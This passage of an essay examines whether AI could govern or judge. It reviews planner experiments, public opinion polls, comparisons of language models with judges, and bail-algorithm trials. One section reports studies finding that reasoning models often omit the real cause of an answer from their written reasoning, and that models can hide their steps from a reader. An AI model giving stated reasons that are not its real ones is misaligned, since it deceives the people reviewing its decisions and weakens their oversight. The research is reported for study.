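It isn't clear what the players approved of. The researchers told one group how the rule worked, but told the other only that the planner wanted everybody to make as much money as possible. People might have liked the rule's greater equality, or knowing what would happen to them. A test that gave both groups equally good explanations could distinguish between these reasons.

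### Recommending who should deal with whom

A planner can also affect how people behave without controlling any money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), people played 15 rounds in networks of 16. A player who cooperated paid 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gained 0.10, so people were again tempted to let others pay. After every round, the planner recommended making some links and breaking others, and the players could refuse.

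About 70% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had risen to 77.7% in the planner's 13 groups and fallen to 42.8% in 11 groups whose links never changed. The planner's strategy explains only part of that difference, because random recommendations kept cooperation at 57.0% and a rule that grouped cooperators together kept it at 61.2%.

The planner moved uncooperative players into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, whereas earlier researchers had tried to cut such players off. It also became more protective of cooperators as the game went on. Uncooperative players still earned at least as much as cooperative ones, so the planner hadn't made selfishness unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that people may have been responding to fairness or to what those around them did.

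They also wrote a simple copy of the planner's strategy, which bases each recommendation on the two players' last choices and the round number. It worked as well as the original in 14 new groups. As in the common-pool game, a machine had found a good rule by a process that was hard to follow, and people could then write down something close to it. When people can write down such a rule, a government could publish it, debate it and pass it as a law without putting a machine in charge. This may not be possible for problems much more complicated than these games.

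### What a majority can overlook

Using votes as an objective removes the need to write down everything people value. But a majority can vote for something that badly harms the minority. Suppose a town of 1,000 people spends £200,000 a year on transport for 50 residents who can't use ordinary buses. A planner could abolish the service and give the other 950 people about £210 each. If people vote according to what they receive, as the simulated players did, this plan would win 95% of the vote.

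Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws do. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the outnumbered player is the rich one. Richer players could also defend themselves by withholding contributions. They did so when the rival planner treated them badly, and its scheme became unpopular with everyone. The 50 residents who need special transport have nothing comparable to withhold, so they would need a right to the service.

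The games also leave out the history behind people's wealth. The experimenters chose at random which player got 10 coins. Outside the laboratory, one family might have saved for decades while another inherited a house, and many people think a fair tax should treat them differently. The players couldn't debate the schemes or propose new ones. Tacchetti and colleagues say that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, because it omits deliberation, institutions and leadership. They also warn that people who know their choices will train a planner may try to manipulate it.

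People who vote on a scheme after ten rounds can judge only what they have experienced, but most of the effects of a pension reform come decades later. Even in the common-pool experiment, people voting after the first of three games would have missed much of the planner's advantage, because groups' earnings rose from game to game under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

Votes also usually go against some people's preferences. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested an interactive display that showed people's personal experiences of policy issues, collected by an AI interviewer, alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust, understanding of other people's views and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their own preferences.

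This could help people accept a fair defeat. But if hearing other residents' stories would also make the 50 people in the example more willing to accept losing their transport, their acceptance wouldn't show that the decision was just.

### The same budget from politicians or an algorithm

The players who preferred the vote-trained planner to human referees didn't know which was which. Koster and colleagues say people might have preferred the humans if they had known. The votes therefore measure whether people liked the schemes, not whether they would accept a machine setting them. Survey experiments test that more directly by describing the same decision and changing who makes it.

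In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. One group read that politicians made the decision, as they do now. Another read that an algorithm made it alone, using all available data. The third read that an algorithm made suggestions and politicians passed them. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, then rated their agreement with statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process" on a scale from 1 to 5.

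The statements covered the three kinds of legitimacy, which concern people's say, the process and the results. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of the group that read about politicians:

| What people rated | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
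| Likelihood of reaching the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Agreement with the decision | −0.35 | About 0 |

People agreed less with the same budget when they thought an algorithm had made it, and they thought it less likely to protect the environment or help the economy. The researchers had expected the algorithm to do better than politicians on these last two measures. People may therefore discount a machine's good results or fail to recognise them. When politicians kept the final decision, most of the gap in ratings disappeared. People still felt they had less of a say than under politicians alone, though they had rated their say there at only 1.90 out of 5.

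The participants were volunteers interested in the topic, 59% had a university-level education, and they answered before most people had used a language model. They also had no evidence that the algorithm was good at budgeting, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an algorithm with a long record of success.

### Learning about the drawbacks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people respond to hearing about an AI system's benefits, with and without its risks. Their 1,198 British participants each read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but also warned that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people might be unable to challenge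 its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them.

Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because one of the two statements measuring trust was that the government can be trusted "to make quick and good decisions", and people had just read that AI would make it more efficient. But the same description made people feel less in control, and they agreed more with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

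Trust in AI fell below trust in human officials when people read any of the three warnings. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, and between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe how a system that works well spreads, people learn more about its drawbacks, and support collapses. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The description of human officials included no matching warning, such as that appeals can take months or that nobody can see inside an official's head. Such a warning might have reduced trust in those officials too. Real users of a service would also learn about its drawbacks gradually, while benefiting from it.

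### What the polls ask

Polls on AI in government give very different results, largely because they ask different questions. The highest support for handing over power comes from Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40 run with the website StoppingSocialism.com. It asked whether, if AI continues to improve, respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. Of those polled, 41% said yes and 49% said no, while 36% supported letting AI determine people's constitutional rights.

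The poll's questions are leading. The first began with statements that AI had made significant advances and that many Americans were unhappy with their politicians. It also offered no middle option, such as AI advising lawmakers. The poll shows that many young voters will consider the idea when asked this way, but it is little evidence of how many would choose it unprompted.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a group that studies public views of AI, did offer alternatives when it asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, which means much of the opposition is to letting anyone else decide, whether human or AI.

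In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, but at least about nine in ten of this group preferred some arrangement other than letting AI decide. When the question assumed that AI was more accurate than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed that humans should decide because they, unlike the AI, have to live with the result. These answers suggest that many people, like Stone and Mittelstadt, distinguish between deciding well and having the right to decide.

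CIP doesn't present its respondents as representative. They all had internet access, and two-thirds were under 35. But a larger American survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, found similar reluctance among 5,154 adults questioned in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. About a quarter would let it assist with parole decisions. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this reluctance, since 72% had used at least one major AI tool.

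Trusting a chatbot is different from accepting government by one. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 55% trust chatbots while about 34% trust the companies that make them. People can trust a chatbot for advice because they are free to ignore it, but they can't ignore a tax assessment. A company they distrust might also have built the system that produced the assessment.

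Many people also doubt that AI would govern well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults that used random sampling, which makes it more reliable than the online polls above. In February and March 2026, 24% expected AI to have a positive impact on "the effectiveness of government services" over the next ten years, and 31% expected a negative one. Among frequent users of AI, 36% expected a positive impact and 24% a negative one. Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, or hopeful people may use it more.

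### Votes and survey answers compared

In both the games and the surveys, people cared about understanding the rules. Players preferred the rule that came with an explanation, and British respondents lost trust when they read that nobody could easily see how the AI decided. People were also fairly comfortable with machines that advise and leave the decision to humans. The network planner only made recommendations, and the EU budget lost little support when politicians approved the algorithm's proposals.

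In voting experiments, most players chose a machine's scheme over one run by trained people, while most survey respondents wouldn't let a machine make the final decision. These results are compatible because the players had experienced the scheme without knowing who ran it, while the respondents knew a machine would decide but had never experienced its decisions. To find out whether experiencing the decisions or knowing a machine made them matters more, researchers could have people live under the same rules for a while, truthfully tell half of them that a machine had set the rules, and let everyone vote on whether to replace the rule-setter.

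Such an experiment would help predict whether a public would accept an automated governor, but not whether the governor deserved it. A popular planner may have wronged a minority, and people can reject a good one because they misunderstand it. When Rutgers asked Americans whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, and daily AI users scored barely higher. People with low scores still have a claim to a say in how they are governed, just as people can vote without passing a test on the tax code.

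Objections are most useful to a government when people give reasons it can check. If people distrust a benefits system because they couldn't challenge its decisions, officials can check whether that is true and, if so, create a right of appeal. This would help claimants more than a campaign to make the system popular.

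## Machine reasoning tested on legal cases

Researchers can also compare a machine's decisions with those of officials whose job is to reason. An appeal judge, for example, seldom hears witnesses. She takes the facts the trial court found, reads the law and both sides' arguments, and writes a decision with reasons. She can't hold a vote or try out a ruling first. Her work is close to governing by reasoning alone, except that the law supplies her aims and a higher court may correct her.

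Language models already do well on legal questions with agreed answers. Lawfare reports that by August 2026 the best model had scored nearly 89% on LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks. It also describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in about 75% of comparisons.

Trial judges also have to establish the facts, for example by deciding which witness to believe. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) counts fact-finding among the reasons not to let AI systems judge. The experiments below test only decisions based on facts already written down.

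### A war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The case was real, but the researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision or weighed against it. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions. If only the law mattered, the judges' decisions would depend on the earlier ruling and not on the defendant's character.

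The earlier ruling had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same four versions to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not, as had been the case for law students in the same experiment. They tried rewording the instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this didn't work. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and ignores everything else.

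The model had no advantage in information, since it and the judges worked from the same packet of facts, briefs and summaries, as Rapoport (2025) points out. But only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the size of the sympathy effect is very uncertain. Spamann and Klöhn also deliberately chose a weak precedent, and a judge who gives one little weight isn't necessarily ignoring the law.

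### A car accident between two states

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a larger experiment with newer models. The original, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. The people involved lived in one state and had the accident in another, and a court in a third state had to choose between the laws of the first two, Kansas and Nebraska. The choice affected how much money the injured person would get, because only one of the two states capped damages.

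For the experiment, half of the judges sat in Wyoming, where courts follow a simple rule and use the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They consider several facts to identify that state, including where the people live. The researchers also varied which state was which, and whether the injured person or the other side was more sympathetic.

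GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time under both the rule and the standard, while the judges reached it about half the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, according to passages from the study that readers quoted on Hacker News.

Tossing a coin would also give the right answer about half the time, and Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges at all. But the judges probably weren't guessing. Klerman and Spamann report in a 2021 draft that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. A judge who always did that would be right in about half the versions, without the choice of law affecting her ruling. A summary that Lutzi (2023) posted for the two researchers also mentions some bias towards the person suing.

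The larger experiment found no effect of sympathy, so it doesn't confirm the most striking result of the war crimes study. The evidence doesn't justify concluding that judges generally decide by how much they like the defendant.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. They acknowledge that this is harder to defend for the South Dakota standard, because a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard gives her. This measure is more convincing for Wyoming, where the rule leaves little to debate. The judges made somewhat fewer errors there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

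One Hacker News reader objected that federal judges leave such technical questions to their clerks and may not have done this kind of analysis themselves in decades. If so, the right human baseline is a judge who has a clerk's memo and whose decision can be appealed. Another reader wondered whether GPT-5's training data included the original experiment. That is possible, since Klerman and Spamann had published it years before. Researchers could check by testing GPT-5 on a newly written case about different states.

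### Law, justice and the balance between them

Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir studied cases that give a judge more reason to want to break the rule than the car accident did. Lawyers use the word *equity* for departing from a rule when applying it would be unjust. Suppose a benefits claimant misses a 30-day appeal deadline by one day because she was in hospital. The rule is clear, but most people would feel that enforcing it was harsh. They might feel differently if she had been six months late, or had simply forgotten.

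Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave short written cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their written reasoning, when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. The human participants considered both law and justice.

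If the models treated the hospital case in the same way, a model told to apply the law would reject the late appeal. A model told to do justice might accept it and give no weight to the deadline, which exists partly so that other people can rely on decisions being final. Whoever writes the instructions would be choosing between law and mercy for every claimant before seeing any of their cases.

The models became a little less rigid under two other instructions, one to consider sympathy for the people in the case and the other to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their predictions of judges are also less reliable than they may look. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term and found that the usual measures overstated how well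 they did.

Katz and Zamir's models are now old. Newer ones may balance better, but Posner and Saran observed a trend towards stricter rule-following.

Applying some legal rules takes a human kind of judgement. For example, a court may decide whether a driver was careful enough by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that chatbots' judgements on such questions came close to people's, though the researchers found some worrying trends. So the models' weakness in Katz and Zamir's study may lie less in understanding what people think is fair than in deciding when fairness should override a rule.

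### Error or judgement

The judges' departures from the law could be mistakes or good judgement that the scoring can't detect. Posner himself has doubts that they are mistakes. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

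One reason to call them mistakes is that legislators can't change anything by passing a law if judges feel free to ignore it. Another is that the sympathies that move judges may have little to do with justice. A war crimes defendant's likeability, for example, is a poor guide to whether the lower court got the law right. The people who lose when a judge bends a rule, such as an insurer's other customers, are also often not in the courtroom.

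The argument for judgement is that nobody can write a rule that works well in every situation. Legislators know this and sometimes rely on courts to soften a rule where it produces a bad result. Katz and Zamir's results are the best evidence for this view, because their human participants responded to the injustice in a case and still gave weight to the law.

But judgement can't fully explain why judges disagreed about the same accident. If awarding full compensation was wise, the judges who applied the cap to the same facts were unwise, and vice versa. Discretion may make both rulings lawful, but the injured person's compensation still depends on which judge hears her case.

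Models reduce that kind of luck. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared three of them with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. This is reasonable when nobody knows the correct sentence, but it assumes that the judges are right on average.

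Consistency can also hide errors. Different judges make different mistakes, and when they disagree, a higher court can see that the law is unclear and settle it. A single model that misreads a statute will misread it in every case, and its consistent rulings will make the misreading look like settled law.

The consistency can also be fragile. The University of Chicago Law School recounts that a federal appeal judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested models on similar questions and found that changing the format of the question could produce wildly different conclusions. A court that always used one format would not detect this inconsistency.

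### The duty to give reasons

If a ruling can follow the letter of the law and still be unjust, the person who loses needs to know what it was based on. Officials in many countries therefore have a legal duty to give reasons. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on the Union's own administration. The duty helps people to appeal and may make officials think harder.

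The law often requires officials to give the reasons they actually relied on. Since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, American courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers can't defend the decision later with better ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the national census because it found the government's stated reason for asking was contrived.

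The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea to automated decisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she might not pay. European data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, argued that its method was a trade secret.

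The court held that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

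This approach suits a credit score, which combines a limited number of facts in a fixed way. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can produce an explanation that any claimant could understand but that may not describe what the model did.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this text accurately records how the models reach their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

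Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39%. In the other cases, the models gave different reasons for the hinted answer. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a reader couldn't use length or detail as a sign of honesty.

In another 2025 study, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether one river is longer than another, and then whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. A model's apparent reliability can therefore vary widely with the test.

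A model's written reasoning is probably more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from someone reading those steps. Calculating a pension under a long statute may be such a task. But a model can decide whether a claimant's excuse is believable without writing out any steps, so the claimant's name or dialect could influence the decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

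The 2026 evidence on legal decisions is less direct. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons changed what people decided but had little effect on the models. That could mean the models write reasons to fit an answer they would have given anyway, but it could equally mean they had already considered the same points without being asked. In his lecture, Posner listed this uncertainty among the main obstacles to AI judges, saying of the models that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

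The war crimes experiment adds to the evidence Chomanski cites that the same is true of human judges. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's character.

Anyone with access to a model can have it decide the same case twice with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a judge who remembers the first decision. Posner and Saran used this method to find that a defendant's likeability didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions, and their result is better evidence than anything the model wrote about itself. The method would also show a claimant which changes to her file would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the EU court suggested. However, it finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test.

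### How shown reasoning affects the people who check it

When an official reviews the model's decisions, as the referees do in Nevada, reading its reasoning ought to help her notice anything it has missed. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this with 752 people playing hiring managers.

Each participant judged 40 job applicants and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision. A hidden formula, based on ratings for education, experience and personality fit, determined who should be hired, and participants could study ten past decisions to work it out. For each applicant, they first made their own choice, then saw an AI system's recommendation and made a final choice. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short piece of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a long one.

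For the first 20 applicants, neither the people nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the other 20, the researchers showed people the rating and told them the AI couldn't see it. This rating had the largest weight in the formula, so people now had a good reason to overrule the AI.

| | No reasoning shown | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
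| Agreed with the AI when people knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from the extra fact, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw the system's reasoning deferred to the system more, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. They also benefited less from knowing that fact themselves. Shortening the reasoning made little difference.

The effect is modest. Everyone still did much better with the extra fact, and most of the gain remained. Among the first 20 applicants, people who saw reasoning did slightly better because trusting the AI was sensible there, which left them less room to improve. This may explain part of the difference in the last row. The participants weren't experts, and the researchers note that professionals might be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed by reasoning in their own jargon.

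A benefits official is often in the same position as these participants, because she has met the claimant and the model has only the file. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, the judge Karin Schwartz (2026) raises a similar worry about courts. As legal AI improves and its obvious errors disappear, she writes, its persuasive analysis leaves judges less room to think independently, which she calls "discretion flattening". An agency could reduce the risk by asking officials to write down anything they know that isn't in the file before they see the model's reasoning. The participants in the experiment had to choose first, which wasn't enough, but they didn't have to state what they knew.

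### Knowing when to pass a case on

Officials can't review every case closely, so a good automated decision-maker should be able to pick out the ones that need a person. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, calls this ability *governability* and defines it as how reliably a system detects its own errors.

Seck built a system that splits a decision into separate steps, such as gathering evidence, checking it against each rule and challenging the conclusion. Depending on what these steps find, the system either completes the decision or waits for a person to review it. He compared it with two standard AI agent designs on 11 appeals by patients whose health insurers had refused to approve a treatment. His system got 10 right, and the others got six and five. He is more interested in *silent errors*, wrong decisions that take effect without any signal to a human, than in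 overall accuracy. The two standard agents made five or six each, and his system made none.

Eleven cases are far too few to establish an accuracy rate, and Seck designed both the system and the test. His summary also seems inconsistent, since it describes two wrong decisions that the system sent for review, while a score of 10 out of 11 allows only one.

A fair test has to report how many correct decisions a system refers to officials, as well as how many wrong ones. A system that referred every case would make no silent errors, but the officials would have as much work as before. Suppose a system decides 1,000 appeals and gets 100 wrong. If it refers 200 cases, including 80 of the mistakes, the other 20 mistakes take effect unseen. Referring 200 cases at random would catch only about 20 mistakes and miss about 80.

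How readily a system should refer cases depends on what is at stake. Ignoring the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct decision, a referral is worth making when

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the system's decision is wrong, *q* is the chance that a reviewer would then correct it, *L* is the harm a wrong decision does, and *C* is the cost of a review. If a review costs £50 and a wrong refusal does £2,000 worth of harm, a perfect reviewer should see every case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If the reviewer would notice only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 5%, and more mistakes take effect. Showing her persuasive reasoning could therefore make a referral less useful.

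The formula needs a reliable estimate of *p*, but some cases have no agreed answer to check the system's against. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises an argument that three kinds of case require a judge to engage with contested values. In *novel* cases, social or technological change has produced facts that lawmakers didn't foresee. In *imprecise* cases, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard doesn't settle whether they meet it. *Incommensurable* cases, such as the one about the garden that some residents wanted to replace with a car park, require weighing things that have no common measure.

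A system may not recognise hard cases. A common way to detect uncertainty is to run a model several times and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. GPT-5 would have passed that check in the accident experiment, because it gave the same answer every time, even under the standard that allowed judges some discretion. The judges' disagreement was the only warning that the case might be hard. An agency could look for similar warnings by having several officials decide a sample of old cases separately. It could then send new cases of the types they disagreed on to a person, even if the system's answers are consistent.

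## Field comparisons of algorithms and human officials

Much of the best field evidence comes from American bail hearings. A judge setting bail has to predict, among other things, whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until the trial. Court and police records later show what happened, so researchers can compare judges and algorithms by their results instead of by what other lawyers think of their reasoning.

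### The missing half of the records

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss a court date or get arrested again. Those 120 are her false negatives. Her false positives are the people among the 200 in jail who would have caused no trouble if released, and nobody can count them. An algorithm that would have released some of the 200 is just as hard to score. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decisions select which cases get a label such as "came back to court".

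Researchers can estimate how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released by assuming that he would have acted like a released defendant with the same age, charge and record. But the judge sees things the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom or a mother who promises to drive her son to his hearing. If she jailed only one of two men with identical records, she may have had a good reason. If so, the assumption would underestimate the jailed man's risk and make any algorithm that recommended releasing him look more accurate than it was.

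Better methods rely on chance. Researchers can use the chance assignment of cases to judges, or they can choose at random which judges' hearings include an algorithm's advice.

### Judges and an algorithm in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the first method on 758,027 cases from New York City. To predict what defendants would do if released, they trained an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

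Judges in the city differed in leniency but heard similar mixtures of defendants, because the courts assigned cases roughly at random. A lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, 150 of whom get into trouble, while a stricter judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, 120 of whom get into trouble. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 900 and have the algorithm choose 100 of them to jail. If 50 of those 100 had got into trouble, the 800 left free would include 100 who did, 20 fewer than under the stricter judge. Because the algorithm chooses only among people who were actually released, the researchers don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved.

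The study's best-known estimates come from a simulation in which the algorithm made all the decisions. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, though Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. They estimated that the algorithm could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

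These estimates require more assumptions than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. Even the most lenient judges jailed some people, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released, under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen in them. They also had to assume that the judges had the same aim the algorithm was given, which was fairly plausible because New York law restricted what judges could consider. But if a judge released a risky defendant so that he could keep his job, the researchers might have counted her decision as a bad prediction. The gains remained when they allowed for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' employment and marriage.

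*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and to treat low-risk defendants accused of something serious as dangerous. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest group. An algorithm trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it was more consistent.

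Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occurred would have been an improvement. Whether letting it make all the decisions would have been better depended on how bad one thought each kind of error was.

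### A randomised trial in Dane County

The New York study was a simulation, and no judge saw the algorithm's predictions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in real hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It uses nine factors, including age and criminal history but not race or sex, to estimate the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay, or demand cash bail.

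For a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the judge and the lawyers received the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. These were interim data, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 draft give the following picture:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
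|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the score | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Randomisation gets round the selective labels problem neatly. Everyone who would stay out of trouble if released falls into one of two groups:

$$\text{would stay out of trouble} = \text{released correctly} + \text{false positives}$$

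A false positive here is an unnecessary demand for cash bail. Because the hearings were divided at random, correct releases and false positives together should make up about the same share of cases in both halves. If a judge correctly releases 600 of 1,000 defendants without the score and 620 of 1,000 with it, the score must have prevented about 20 false positives, even though nobody knows how many remain. The researchers can count false negatives directly, since these are people who got into trouble after release.

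Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error, overall or for men, women, white and non-white defendants separately. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but a small improvement could still go undetected in a sample of this size.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which found similar results in the complete data. Seeing the score moved officials' decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new offences, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score, compared with 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the score and 27% in the group without it faced allegations of new criminal activity, a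 difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt, a county policy manager, announced in a December 2019 memo that from January 2020 officials would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody.

### The score and a language model without the judge

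The score never decided a case by itself in the trial, but the researchers could still work out limits on how well it would have done. In the half of the hearings without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom it would have recommended cash bail, and records show how they behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge required bail and the score would have recommended release, so nobody knows what those people would have done without bail.

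If, say, two-thirds of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the score would have added 130 false positives. It could have removed at most 89, if all of those people were harmless, leaving at least 41 more false positives than the judge made. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied a more careful version of this reasoning to the actual outcomes and found that the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives, with no clear difference in false negatives.

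They also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and give its reasons. It too chose unnecessary bail far more often than the judge, both overall and in every subgroup.

Some of this may be due to severity rather than poor prediction. Both the score and Llama 3 were harsher than the judge, and raising the level of risk at which they recommended bail would have reduced their false positives but increased their false negatives. Llama 3's instructions included both the risk of unnecessary jail and the risks of release, but not how to weigh them. The model also had no chance to use its main advantage, the ability to read police reports and lawyers' arguments.

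Llama 3 is very old by the standards of late 2026, and later studies don't settle how a current model would do. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a test in which a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing useful to the ordinary case data. None of those data predicted reoffending well, so they may have contained little that any model could use. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested models on case reports and mugshots, but scored them on agreement with past bail decisions, which may have been wrong.

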